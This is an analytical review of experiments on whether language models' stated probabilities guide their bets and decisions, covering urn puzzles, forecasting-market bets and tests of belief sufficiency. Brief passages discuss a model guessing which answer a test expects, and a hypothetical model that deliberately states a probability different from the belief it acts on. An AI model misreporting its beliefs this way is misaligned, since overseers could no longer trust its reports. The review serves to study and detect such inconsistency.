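Option order can't explain most of Tak and colleagues' results, but it could explain all of Bini and colleagues'. A preference for options with stated numbers fits both sets of results at least as well as ambiguity aversion does. Neither experiment disguised the puzzle, so the models in both could have answered from recall.

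### Rewording the puzzle

Small changes to the urn question would make these explanations predict different choices:

| Change | Explanation tested | Choice if the explanation is right | Choice under ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the unknown urn first | Option order | Unknown urn | Known urn |
| Describe the known urn as having "as many red balls as black", and the unknown urn as having "50 balls, numbered 1 to 50, each red or black" | Preference for stated numbers | Unknown urn | Known urn |
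| Replace the urns with two depots, one sending half its parcels north and half south, the other dividing them in an unknown way | Recall | No consistent choice | Depot with the known split |
| Tell the model that at least 60 of the unknown urn's 100 balls are red, and pay only for red | Recall | Known urn | Unknown urn |
| Reduce the known urn to 49 winning balls out of 100 | Breaking a tie | Unknown urn | Known urn, unless the aversion is very weak |

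The version with at least 60 red balls is particularly useful because the familiar answer, the known urn, is wrong. Every possible mixture in the unknown urn gives a better chance of winning, so even an agent that considers only the worst case should choose it. A model that still picks the known urn is probably repeating the answer to the original puzzle or responding to the word "unknown".

The depot version would not disguise the problem if the model still recognized its structure. For reasoning models, the experimenter can search the reasoning text for Ellsberg's name or for remarks about ambiguity aversion. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it preferred \$20 or \$30, its reasoning included speculation about what the question was testing and which answer the user expected. Similar remarks about the urns would be evidence of recall, but their absence wouldn't rule it out, because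 something the model doesn't mention can still influence its choice.

People often prefer ambiguity when the chance of winning is low, and an experimenter could test whether a model does the same. Suppose drawing a red ball wins, and one urn has exactly 10 red balls out of 100, while the other has 100 balls of ten colours in unknown proportions. A model that had learned human preferences in detail might choose the unknown urn, whereas one that favours stated numbers or always assumes the worst odds would choose the known urn. The experimenter should repeat the question with each of the other nine colours in place of red, since a model could also choose the unknown urn because it gives red more than a 10% chance there.

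Testing Levi's interpretation requires a "no preference" option, which neither urn experiment gave the model. An indifferent agent would choose that option when the known urn had 50 winning balls, but would choose the unknown urn when the known one had 49. An agent that couldn't rank the bets might choose "no preference" in both cases.

None of the three studies measured matching probabilities for the urns or compared the models' choices with the probabilities they state for each colour. Bini and colleagues did ask the models for a confidence between 0 and 1, but only in their choice of urn. The studies also did not test any large reasoning models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, as do the newest models in Bini and colleagues' experiment, and the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models have at most 8 billion parameters.

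A more informative experiment would vary the number of winning balls in the known urn, for both colours and in both orders, and ask for the probability of each colour in separate conversations. With 240 conversations per colour and choices as variable as in the invented kidney example, each matching probability would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If a model stated 50% for each colour but had matching probabilities of 45%, the gap would be too large to attribute to sampling noise. Running the same experiment with the depots would show whether the gap depends on the model recognizing the urns.

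## Whether bets on real questions follow the stated number

The urn experiments recorded models' choices but didn't compare them with the models' stated probabilities. Pal and colleagues made that comparison on real forecasting questions in a November 2025 paper. They found that models often bet against their own beliefs, and that the GPT models did so most of the time. Ten months later, Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability predicted most of the best models' choices. Both results can be right, because the experiments tested different models and counted different things as a mismatch.

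### Betting against a market price

Pal and colleagues took questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, using only those that opened after every model's training data ended. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have at least \$100 billion in revenue in 2027. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models. After eliciting a model's belief, the researchers gave it \$100 and a market probability, and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs to maximize either linear or logarithmic utility.

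Suppose the market puts an event at 30% and the model states 45%. A contract that pays \$1 if the event happens costs 30 cents and is worth 45 cents to the model. With linear utility, it should put all \$100 on Yes. With logarithmic utility, the best share of its capital is

$$\frac{p-m}{1-m} = \frac{0.45-0.30}{1-0.30} \approx 0.21,$$

where $p$ is the model's probability and $m$ is the market's, so it should put \$21 on Yes. If it puts \$50 on No instead, it has taken the wrong side of the market and is \$71 away from its best bet.

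The researchers compared these distances with those of two simple strategies. In this example, someone who never bets would be \$21 away. Someone who bets as if every event had a 50% chance would put \$29 on Yes and be \$7 away. With logarithmic utility, most models were further, on average, from the best bets for their stated probabilities than either strategy was.

Some of that distance could come from bets of the wrong size, so Pal and colleagues also checked which side each model took. Every model took the side favoured by its belief at most 79% of the time, under either utility function and with either way of measuring belief. Several strong models, including the GPT models, bet against their own beliefs on most questions.

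The bets evidently followed some systematic pattern. Random choice would put a model on the right side about half the time, so it doesn't explain a result that bad. Each model also tended to take the same side under linear and logarithmic utility, with a correlation of around 90%.

The models may have bet on whichever outcome they considered more likely and ignored the price. In the example, No is more likely, at 55%, but Yes is the better bet. A model that bets this way takes the wrong side whenever its stated probability lies between the market's and 50%. If its forecasts are usually less extreme than the market's, it will look inconsistent on most questions. The coin-toss warm-up couldn't have revealed this pattern, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. Counting the mismatches in which the stated probability lies between the market's and 50% would test this explanation.

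The market price is also evidence about the event, and the models received it only when they bet. A sensible forecaster who started at 45% might move to 38% after seeing a market price of 30%, which would reduce the best bet under logarithmic utility from \$21 to \$11. This could explain some of the gap between the models' bets and the ideal ones. It's a poor explanation for bets on the wrong side, because 38% is still above the market's 30%.

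Pal and colleagues found that models bet against the probabilities they stated in words. The models also bet against another measure of their beliefs, the token probabilities of "T" and "F" when they were asked to answer with only one of those letters. That second conflict alone would be weak evidence of inconsistency, because token probabilities can differ from the probability a model states.

### Searching for answers and defending them

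Pal and colleagues also ran two tests that didn't involve bets. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that always gave the right answer, but were told to use it only if they were unsure. The researchers used a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, to measure whether a model answered without searching more often when its confidence was higher. This didn't require them to assume a confidence level at which a model should search. Most correlations were positive but well below 1. For Mistral Small's stated confidences, the correlation was close to zero.

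In the other test, the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed the answer. A consistent model should keep the answers it is confident in and change the others more often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best, and the two Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when challenged. It kept right answers 34 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 17 points for GPT-4o and 8 for GPT-4o mini. Its choices apparently carried information about correctness that its measured confidence lacked, which violates belief sufficiency. A model can therefore score low on consistency because the confidence measure is poor, even if its decisions are fairly good.

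More accurate models tended to be more consistent across the three tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 between accuracy and consistency. The average for calibration was 0.17. In the betting test, the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 for accuracy and from −0.46 to 0.25 for calibration. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the betting correlations did. Pal and colleagues also measured accuracy and calibration on a separate set of older Metaculus questions, because they needed questions with known answers. The betting results therefore don't establish whether more accurate or better calibrated models bet more consistently with their stated probabilities.

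In the same paper, confidence measured by sampling, or how often a model repeats an answer, had an average consistency of 0.61, compared with 0.36 for stated confidence, although the two were about equally well calibrated. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers used sampling only in the test where they challenged the model's answers, and stated confidence only in the other two tests.

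Pal and colleagues suggest two causes for the mismatches. Their methods may have failed to capture the confidence that the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence that guides their decisions. They think both probably contributed.

### One decision in three wordings

Smolin and Wilder asked for many more answers about each case, which makes it easier to see how a mismatch arises. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

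- **Kidney disease:** whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf:** whether a particular player in this game of hidden roles is a werewolf, given the transcript so far. The transcripts came from games between frontier language models.
- **Social science:** whether people in one condition of a survey experiment gave a higher average response than people in the other.

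Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges of probability. One asked for an ordinary decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were four matched triplets, each of which presents the same decision as a probability threshold, a bet and a pair of costs:

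| $r$ | Act if the probability is at least | Bet | Cost of a missed case compared with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | 2 times |
| 4 | 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times |
| 9 | 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times |
| 19 | 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times |

For $r = 2$, the bet is worth taking when the probability is above one third. In the screening decision, an agent that gives disease a probability $p$ expects a penalty of $2p$ if it doesn't screen and $1-p$ if it does, so screening is better when $2p > 1-p$, which again means $p > 1/3$. At 40%, the bet gains 0.2 points on average, and the expected penalty is 0.6 with screening and 0.8 without. At 30%, the bet loses 0.1 points on average, and the expected penalty is 0.7 with screening and 0.6 without. The same algebra gives a threshold of $1/(r+1)$ for any $r$.

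The instructions could conflict with common sense. In the social science domain, the model had to decide which condition researchers should test again. At $r = 2$, it should choose condition A even if A has only a 40% chance of producing the higher average, so it has to follow the stated rule instead of picking the more likely winner.

### Predicting choices from one number

Smolin and Wilder treat belief as a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 for each case, which they infer from the model's answers. For each yes-or-no decision, the log-odds of acting depend on the log-odds of the belief:

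$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \beta\left(\ln\frac{z}{1-z} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right).$$

Here $t$ is the decision threshold, where the model is as likely to act as not, and $\beta$ measures how sharply its choices change around that point. Each prompt has its own $t$ and $\beta$. The researchers set the scale by assuming that a model's stated numerical probabilities for a case average out to $z$.

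Suppose $z$ is 60%, so the odds of disease are 1.5 to 1. If the threshold is one third, or odds of 0.5 to 1, the odds of disease are three times the threshold odds. With $\beta = 3$, the odds of accepting the bet are $3^3$, or 27 to 1, so the model accepts it 96% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of accepting are 3 to 1, so the model accepts 75% of the time. If $\beta$ is 3 but the threshold is 75%, the model accepts only 11% of the time.

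The researchers estimated $t$ and $\beta$ from 80% of the cases, including some they used to decide when to stop fitting, and tested the predictions on the remaining 20%. For each test case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. They dropped any case in which they couldn't parse all 16 answers, which for Llama 3.1 70B left only 63% of the Werewolf games.

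They scored the predictions by concordance. For bets, this is the chance that the method ranks a patient whose bet the model accepted above one whose bet it declined, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and $z$ accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing a more flexible curve barely changed the predictions, so there was no sign that the models used a separate belief when betting.

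In a harder test, the researchers used the instructed thresholds, with a single adjustment shared by all prompts, instead of fitting a threshold for each prompt. They fitted the formula to two of the three wordings and predicted choices under the third. They also left whole domains out of the fitting. Predictions remained good for the best models, where $z$ accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation, but became much worse for weaker models.

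For the best models, the numerical probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive performance. This figure compares concordance above chance. If all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, for example, and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be

$$\frac{0.87-0.50}{0.90-0.50} = 92.5\%.$$

Two of the 15 answers to be predicted were judgements of likelihood, which should be easier to predict from a stated probability than bets are. Even so, the result is good evidence that the best models' statements and decisions are based on the same underlying estimate.

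A model's choices can be predictable from its stated probabilities even if it acts at the wrong thresholds. Suppose a model accepts 2:1 bets only when it states a probability of at least 60%. Its choices are perfectly predictable from its stated probabilities, but it refuses many bets that those probabilities imply it should take. Detecting this requires the fitted thresholds.

### Why bets can have higher thresholds

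Weaker models often had higher thresholds for bets than for the matching decisions, and misstated probabilities don't explain this difference. If a model states 60% whenever it acts on a belief of 45%, its thresholds will look too high under all three wordings, not only for bets.

All the bets win if the event happens and lose if it doesn't, so anything that makes a model reluctant to bet raises the threshold. The table shows what some kinds of reluctance would do, assuming that the model otherwise follows its stated probability:

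| Attitude to the bet | 2:1 | 4:1 | 9:1 | 19:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about expected points | 33.3% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Risk aversion (logarithmic utility and a capital of 10 points) | 36.6% | 23.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Gives losses twice the weight of gains | 50.0% | 33.3% | 18.2% | 9.5% |
| Ambiguity aversion (reduces the chance of winning by a quarter) | 44.4% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
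| Ambiguity insensitivity (uses $0.05 + 0.75p$ as the chance of winning) | 37.8% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 0% |

This type of risk aversion has the largest relative effect at long odds. Ambiguity aversion raises every threshold by a third, and insensitivity makes the model too willing to accept long odds. Comparing thresholds across the four bets could help separate these explanations, although a real model may show several of these effects at once.

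The wording is another possible cause. Smolin and Wilder asked whether the model would recommend accepting the bet, and a model might recommend a gamble less readily than a medical test. The order of the options is a less likely cause. "Accept the bet" always came first, so a tendency to choose the first option would make a model accept more bets and lower its threshold.

Adding a bet that pays if the patient is healthy would narrow the explanations further. If a model states a 60% chance of disease, a 2:1 bet on disease is worth 0.8 points on average and a 2:1 bet on no disease is worth 0.2. Accepting both guarantees a gain of one point. A model that really puts disease at 30% should refuse the bet on disease and accept the other. A model that refuses both is averse to something about the bets. Offering the same payoffs on a draw from an urn with 60 winning balls out of 100 would show whether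 it is still averse when the chances are known.

### How much depends on the reasoning

All of Smolin and Wilder's prompts asked the model to reason before answering, so two answers about the same patient could follow different lines of reasoning. To measure how much this affected the answers, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case without asking for a number, then asked for the probability in several separate continuations of the same reasoning text. With 30 cases, five reasoning texts per case and five answers per text, each model gave 750 answers in each domain.

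This experiment produced the earlier estimate that about half of the variation within a case comes from the reasoning text. Suppose the stated probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Two answers from separate conversations would then typically differ by about 14 points, and two that share their reasoning would differ by about 10. So a modest gap between a stated probability and a bet could arise because the model reasoned differently in the two conversations, even if each answer followed from its own reasoning.

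In a second experiment, the researchers collected all 16 answers after each of 20 reasoning texts per case. They predicted decisions from likelihood answers, and likelihood answers from decisions, pairing answers that followed either the same text or different texts about the same case. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the text was the same. They were usually still better than chance when the texts differed, so much of a model's estimate carried over between lines of reasoning.

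Using the same reasoning for the stated probability and the bet makes the comparison fairer, but also makes the two answers less independent. If the reasoning already calls disease "very unlikely", both answers could be based on that phrase. To test whether a stated probability predicts what a model will do in a new conversation, an experimenter should keep the reasoning separate and average over many conversations.

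### Comparing the two studies

A mismatch between statements and choices can take several forms, and the two studies are sensitive to different ones. Consider a series of 2:1 bets, which a model should accept above a stated probability of one third:

| Failure | What the model does | On the correct side of the market? | Predictable from its stated probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Accepts mostly below one third and refuses mostly above it | Usually not | Not by a method that requires $\beta$ to be positive |
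| Shifted threshold | Accepts only above 60% | Not when the stated probability is between 33% and 60% | Yes |
| Noise | Accepts 45% of the time at a stated 20%, and 58% at a stated 60% | Only slightly more often than chance | Poorly |

A model that always bets on the likelier outcome would have a threshold of 50% at any odds. It would do badly in Pal and colleagues' market but very well in Smolin and Wilder's main prediction test, because its choices would follow from its beliefs. Fitting its threshold would show this habit, because the threshold would stay at 50% when the instructed one fell from 33.3% to 5%. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds moved with the instructions, so it didn't have this habit on these problems. Wang and colleagues found a related failure when they penalized wrong answers. The models' confidence was informative, but they were strongly inclined to answer even when the penalty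 was high.

Different criteria don't explain everything, because the models of 2024 and 2025 were only moderately consistent even in the search test, which allowed each model its own threshold. Smolin and Wilder also found noisy choices in weaker models and increasingly sharp thresholds in stronger ones. Both studies suggest that older and smaller models had a real problem, and that it has become much less severe in the best recent models.

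It is harder to say how much smaller, because the studies had no models in common. The closest pair is Llama 3.1 8B in the market experiment and Llama 3.1 70B in the later one. The tasks also differed in difficulty. In the market, a model had to forecast a future event, compare its forecast with someone else's probability, choose a side and decide how much to stake. In the later study, a model was given a detailed description of the case and chose between two options, without seeing a competing forecast. Giving the Metaculus bets to GPT-5.6 Terra would help show whether the improvement extends to markets.

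### Stakes in a fictional currency

The size of a stake could reveal more about a model's confidence than whether it accepts or declines a bet. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested this in a small pilot. Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predicted "yes" or "no" on whether six other models would correctly answer each of 100 maths and logic questions. In one of two conditions, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of a made-up currency, LLMCoin, on each prediction at even odds, starting with a million. Each predictor completed three runs per condition, giving nine runs and 5,400 predictions in each.

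Accuracy was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.089$). The stakes may not have caused even this small difference, because the prompts also described the model as an "expert gambler" in one condition and a "careful forecaster" in the other. Over the four rounds, accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points with stakes and 2.9 without, and that difference was significant. Nearly half of the extra improvement came from the models with stakes being 4.1 points less accurate in the first round.

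The stakes themselves were informative:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco interprets this as a confidence signal that a plain "yes" or "no" doesn't provide. But some of the pattern may come from changes between rounds. The average bankroll grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, and accuracy rose over the same period, so larger bets could go with better predictions even if the models didn't distinguish between easy and hard questions within a round.

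A stake also can't be converted directly into a probability. At even odds, a model maximizing its expected coins should stake the maximum on the predictions it is most confident in until the bankroll runs out, and one coin on each of the others. With the average bankrolls in the pilot, this strategy would have produced about 850 stakes of 100,000 coins over the nine runs. The models placed only 170 stakes of 40,000 coins or more, although the prompt told them to maximize their final balance. They may have been cautious, or they may not have worked out the best strategy.

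The pilot didn't collect stated probabilities, so it can't show whether the stakes matched the probabilities the models would have stated. A larger study could collect the probability of each prediction in a separate conversation and compare it with the stakes from the same round.

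## Tests that do not assume what the model wants

What a bet reveals about a model's belief depends partly on how much the model values the prize, and this was also true of Todasco's coins. In February 2026, Yamin and colleagues proposed tests that do not assume what the agent values. They have since revised and retitled the paper.

These tests check whether any preferences could lead an agent that really held the stated probability to make the model's choices. If none could, the stated probability isn't the belief behind the choices.

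### An agent that makes some mistakes

A strict expected-utility maximizer always takes the best option, whereas language models often answer the same question differently. Yamin and colleagues therefore test for a perturbed utility maximizer, an agent whose choices are partly random but favour options with higher expected utility. Suppose there are two possible states, disease and no disease, and the agent gives disease a probability $p$. The expected utility of action $a$ is

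$$v_a(p) = (1-p)\,u(a,0) + p\,u(a,1),$$

where 1 stands for disease and 0 for no disease. The agent takes each action with a chance $\lambda_a$, and it sets these chances to maximize

$$\sum_a \lambda_a v_a(p) - C(\lambda).$$

Without $C$, it would always take the action with the highest expected utility. $C$ is a strictly convex function, typically one that makes certainty costly, so the agent spreads its choices over several actions and gives more weight to the better ones. A common version of $C$ leads to the logit rule, which Helzner also used, with chances proportional to $e^{v_a/\beta}$. In the original kidney bet, accepting is worth 0.8 points on average and refusing is worth nothing. With $\beta = 0.5$, the agent accepts

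$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.8/0.5}} \approx 83\%$$

of the time. An agent that believed 60% and followed this rule would still refuse about one offer in six.

The experimenter doesn't need to know $u$ or $C$. Two consequences of the formula hold for all of them, and each provides a test.

### Knowing more than the stated number

The first consequence is that the patient's details affect the agent's choices only through $p$. If the stated probability is the agent's belief, then

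$$\Pr(\text{action} \mid p, \text{outcome}) = \Pr(\text{action} \mid p).$$

Belief sufficiency is the condition that a model's choices carry no information about the outcome beyond what the model's stated probability provides. If it holds, then among patients to whom the model gives a 60% chance of having a disease, it is no more likely to diagnose the disease in those who have it than in those who don't, because its choices depend only on the 60%.

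Now suppose a model states 60% for each of 100 patients and makes these diagnoses:

| | Model diagnoses disease | Model diagnoses no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 50 | 10 |
| Patient doesn't have it | 10 | 30 |

The model gives each of the 100 patients a 60% probability of having the disease, and 60 of them have it, so its stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But 83% of the patients it diagnoses with the disease have it, compared with 25% of the others. The model evidently used information in its diagnoses that it left out of its stated probabilities. Weighing the two kinds of error differently wouldn't explain this, and neither would risk aversion, loss aversion or distorted probabilities. They would all act on the same 60% for every patient, so they couldn't separate the two groups.

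One innocent explanation is that the model's preferences may vary between patients. For example, it might consider a missed diagnosis worse in older patients and so diagnose disease more readily in them. If older patients are also ill more often than its stated probabilities imply, its diagnoses will carry information about who is ill that those probabilities lack.

The other explanation for a failed test is noise in the model's statements. Suppose the model's estimates for two patients are 50% and 70%, but it happens to state 60% for both when the experimenter asks. Its decisions in other conversations still reflect 50% and 70%, so they contain information that the recorded statements lack. Repeated statements about the same case often vary by around 10 percentage points, so even a model with one stable estimate per patient should fail a sensitive enough test.

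### Choices that move with the stated probability

The second consequence concerns how choices change as the probability rises. Let $d_a = u(a,1) - u(a,0)$ be how much more an action is worth if the patient has the disease. Let $q$ be the agent's chances of taking each action at a belief of $p$, and $q'$ its chances at a higher belief $p'$. Since each set of chances is the best one at its own belief,

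$$\sum_a q_a v_a(p) - C(q) \ge \sum_a q'_a v_a(p) - C(q'),$$

$$\sum_a q'_a v_a(p') - C(q') \ge \sum_a q_a v_a(p') - C(q).$$

Adding these cancels $C$. Expected utility changes by $(p'-p)\,d_a$ between the two beliefs, so what remains is

$$(p'-p)\sum_a (q'_a - q_a)\,d_a \ge 0.$$

The average $d$ of the agent's choices therefore can't fall as its belief rises. This monotonicity condition means that as disease becomes more likely, the agent shifts towards actions that are worth relatively more when the patient is ill.

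With two actions, the share of each must keep moving in one direction. A model that diagnoses disease 20% of the time when it states 20%, 70% of the time when it states 50%, and 40% of the time when it states 80% violates the condition. With three actions, more patterns are possible:

| Stated probability | No disease | Defer | Disease | Average $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.1 |
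| 50% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.9 |

Deferral rises and then falls, but the choices satisfy monotonicity if $d$ is 0 for "no disease", 0.5 for deferring and 1 for "disease".

Because the model's preferences are unknown, Yamin and colleagues use linear programs to search for the values of $d$, from 0 to 1, that maximize the smallest upward step. A positive result means the choices are strictly monotone, as a strictly convex $C$ requires. A negative result means no preferences fit the choices. In the two-action example, the best result is −0.3 because the share of "disease" diagnoses falls from 70% to 40%.

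A result of exactly zero satisfies only a weak version of the condition, which can rule out almost nothing. If a model never defers, one can set $d$ to 1 for deferring and 0 for both diagnoses, and the average is then always zero, however erratic the diagnoses are. Strict monotonicity is more informative, but it doesn't require sensible preferences. A model that diagnoses disease less often as its stated probability of disease rises would pass, because an agent that preferred wrong diagnoses would do the same.

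Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, provided that $C$ only has to be convex, not strictly convex. If a model satisfies both, there is a perturbed utility maximizer that believes the stated probabilities and would produce exactly the same combination of statements, choices and outcomes. Monotonicity guarantees that some $C$ makes the observed choices optimal at every stated probability. Belief sufficiency guarantees that an agent guided only by the stated probability reproduces the observed relationship between choices and outcomes. To rule out that the model believes what it states, the experimenter would then have to ask other questions, because no further analysis of the same data could do so.

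### Four diagnoses and four model configurations

The experiment used four medical questions: whether a patient has structural heart disease, whether a patient has diabetes or prediabetes, whether a child has a fever, and whether a crying infant has colic. The first two used real patient data, and the others used probability networks built by an expert in paediatric medicine. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per question, with five repetitions of each. In one prompt, they asked for the probability of the condition. In another, they asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. They counted a "no" to the first part as deferring.

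All 16 combinations of model and question violated belief sufficiency. In the revised paper, the average gap is small for the strongest models and about 15% for Llama. The first version shows how much the results vary by question. It compares how well a statistical model predicts the decision from the stated probability alone and how well it does when it also knows the outcome. These are the percentage improvements in log loss, a measure of prediction error:

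| | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.2 | 16.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Colic | 11.5 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fever | 4.7 | 12.7 | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 2.8 | −2.4 | 12.3 |

The improvement was statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations. Llama is no worse than DeepSeek R1 on this measure, so the models' ranking depends on how one measures the gap.

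A different method found the violation in all 16 combinations. It estimates how much information decisions and outcomes share once the stated probability is known. The two methods sometimes disagree sharply. The largest estimate, 0.42 for Llama on colic, should correspond to an improvement of more than a quarter in log loss, but the actual improvement was 0.6% and not significant. This is possibly because the five answers about a patient share one outcome, which can create a spurious dependence if the method treats them as five separate patients. The size of the violations is therefore less certain than the count of 16 out of 16 suggests.

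To check whether preferences that vary between patients explain the violations, Yamin and colleagues also gave the statistical model the patient's details. Adding the outcome then helped less, but the improvement was still significant in 12 combinations. They conclude that the patient's details don't explain all of the inconsistency. That conclusion is doubtful because the language model never saw the outcome. Its decision can be related to the outcome only through the description it read, so a statistical model that made perfect use of the description would gain nothing from the outcome, whether or not the language model was consistent. The improvement more likely remained because 200 cases weren't enough to learn how each detail affected the decisions.

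Poor calibration doesn't account for the violations. When the researchers replaced the stated probabilities with recalibrated ones, the estimated dependence rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. Recalibration can't add information about a patient that the stated probability lacks, and the method they used can lose information by merging neighbouring values.

The monotonicity results were better, with choices strictly monotone in nine combinations and violating the condition in only one. The first version of the paper compared the answers in pairs and found significant violations between "yes" and "no" only for Llama on diabetes. Most of the other significant violations involved deferring. GPT-5 with high reasoning had none on any question.

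These models all date from 2025. Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency test in the three domains of their own study and found that the leftover dependence was typically small for capable models. Their hidden-belief model also allows for noise in the stated probability, so a variable answer is less likely to be counted as a separate belief.

### Stated probabilities that should average out

A further test uses only stated probabilities. By the law of iterated expectation, a forecast made before learning a fact must equal the average of the forecasts one would make after learning it:

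$$P(\text{disease}) = \sum_j P(\text{disease} \mid z_j)\,P(z_j),$$

where the $z_j$ are the possible values of the fact. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of diabetes. It also puts the chance that the patient has high blood pressure at 50%, and the chance of diabetes at 50% with high blood pressure and 20% without it. The average is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 35\%$, so the error is 5 percentage points, or 17% of the original forecast.

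Because any estimate is slightly inconsistent, Yamin and colleagues compared the language models' errors with those of a statistical model trained on the correct probabilities. The language models' errors were usually much larger. No model was consistently best, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. This makes sense because an agent can act on its stated probabilities even if they are inconsistent with each other.

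The researchers also promised to score the stated probabilities, by squared error in some prompts and by absolute error in others. Squared error rewards honest reports, but absolute error rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely has an expected absolute error of 0.48 if they report 60% and only 0.40 if they report 100%. GPT-5 with high reasoning changed its answers by only 6 or 7 points under either rule, less than they varied when the prompt stayed the same, so it evidently wasn't exaggerating to improve its score. Llama's answers moved by about 22 points under both rules, so it was probably reacting to the additional text and not to the incentive.

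### Distortions that pass both tests

Suppose a model states the square of its belief, so it states 36% when it believes 60% and 64% when it believes 80%. Each stated number corresponds to exactly one belief and so contains the same information, which means the model satisfies belief sufficiency. The stated number also rises with the belief, so the model satisfies monotonicity in a two-state problem. It passes both tests even though nearly every probability it states differs from its belief.

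The distortion would look like an unusual preference. If the model cares only about expected points, it accepts a 2:1 bet when its belief exceeds one third, which corresponds to a stated probability above one ninth. An experimenter who took the stated probabilities as the model's beliefs would infer that winning two points matters eight times as much to the model as losing one. At 4:1, the inferred ratio would be 24. The experimenter might find these ratios suspicious, but could reject them only by assuming something about how the model values points, which these tests were designed to avoid. Bets with stated payoffs can therefore detect some distortions that these tests can't, provided the experimenter is willing to make that assumption.

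The iterated-expectation test would sometimes reveal that a model states the squares of its probabilities. Suppose the model believes that disease is 50% likely, and that a scan is equally likely to be positive, which would raise this to 80%, or negative, which would lower it to 20%. If it squares these probabilities, it states 25% before the scan and 64% or 4% after it. The last two average 34% rather than 25%, so the model fails the test. If it halves them instead, it states 25% before the scan and 40% or 10% after it, and the last two average 25%. A model that halves every probability of disease, but states the chance of a positive scan honestly, passes all three tests.

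An ambiguity-averse model can pass both tests of decisions as well. If it reduces every unstated chance of winning by a quarter, it needs a higher belief to accept a bet, but its choices still depend on the patient only through that belief, and it still accepts more often as the belief rises. The random part of the formula can also represent caution about the worst case. For any well-behaved $C$, maximizing the original formula is equivalent to choosing the chances $\lambda$ that maximize

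$$\min_e \left[\sum_a \lambda_a\,(v_a(p) + e_a) + K(e)\right],$$

where $e_a$ is a change in the value of action $a$ and $K$ is a penalty that limits how bad these changes can be. An agent that prepares for the worst such change therefore counts as a perturbed utility maximizer. Separating ambiguity aversion from belief still requires further choices, such as matching a bet on the event and a bet against it with lotteries.

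The sufficiency test also needs hundreds of cases with known outcomes. It works for patients whose diagnosis is known, but a model's forecast of an AI company's revenue in 2027 can't be tested until the result is in, and even then it would be only one case.

The tests also can't rule out deliberate misreporting. Suppose a model states a 20% chance of illness for some patients it believes are 70% likely to be ill. If it treats them based on the 70% belief, it should fail the sufficiency test, because the patients it treats will be ill more often than the others with the same stated probability. If it also acts as though the chance were 20%, it passes. Yamin and colleagues therefore say the tests can show that stated probabilities can't be the beliefs behind a model's choices, but that passing doesn't prove that they are.

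### Inferring preferences from statements and choices

If a model's stated probabilities are close enough to its beliefs, an experimenter can use them to infer its preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, a May 2026 study by members of the same team, did this with the same four medical questions and model configurations. It assumed that a model weighs three costs: $c_{FP}$ for a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ for a missed case and $c_D$ for deferring. The expected costs are

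$$L_{\text{disease}} = (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad L_{\text{no disease}} = p\,c_{FN}, \qquad L_{\text{defer}} = c_D.$$

For example, suppose a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm, and deferring costs half as much as a false alarm. The best choice is then "no disease" when $p$ is below 12.5%, "disease" when it is above 50%, and deferring in between. The study assumed the logit rule and found the costs that made the model's choices most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, because doubling the costs and $\beta$ together leaves the choices unchanged.

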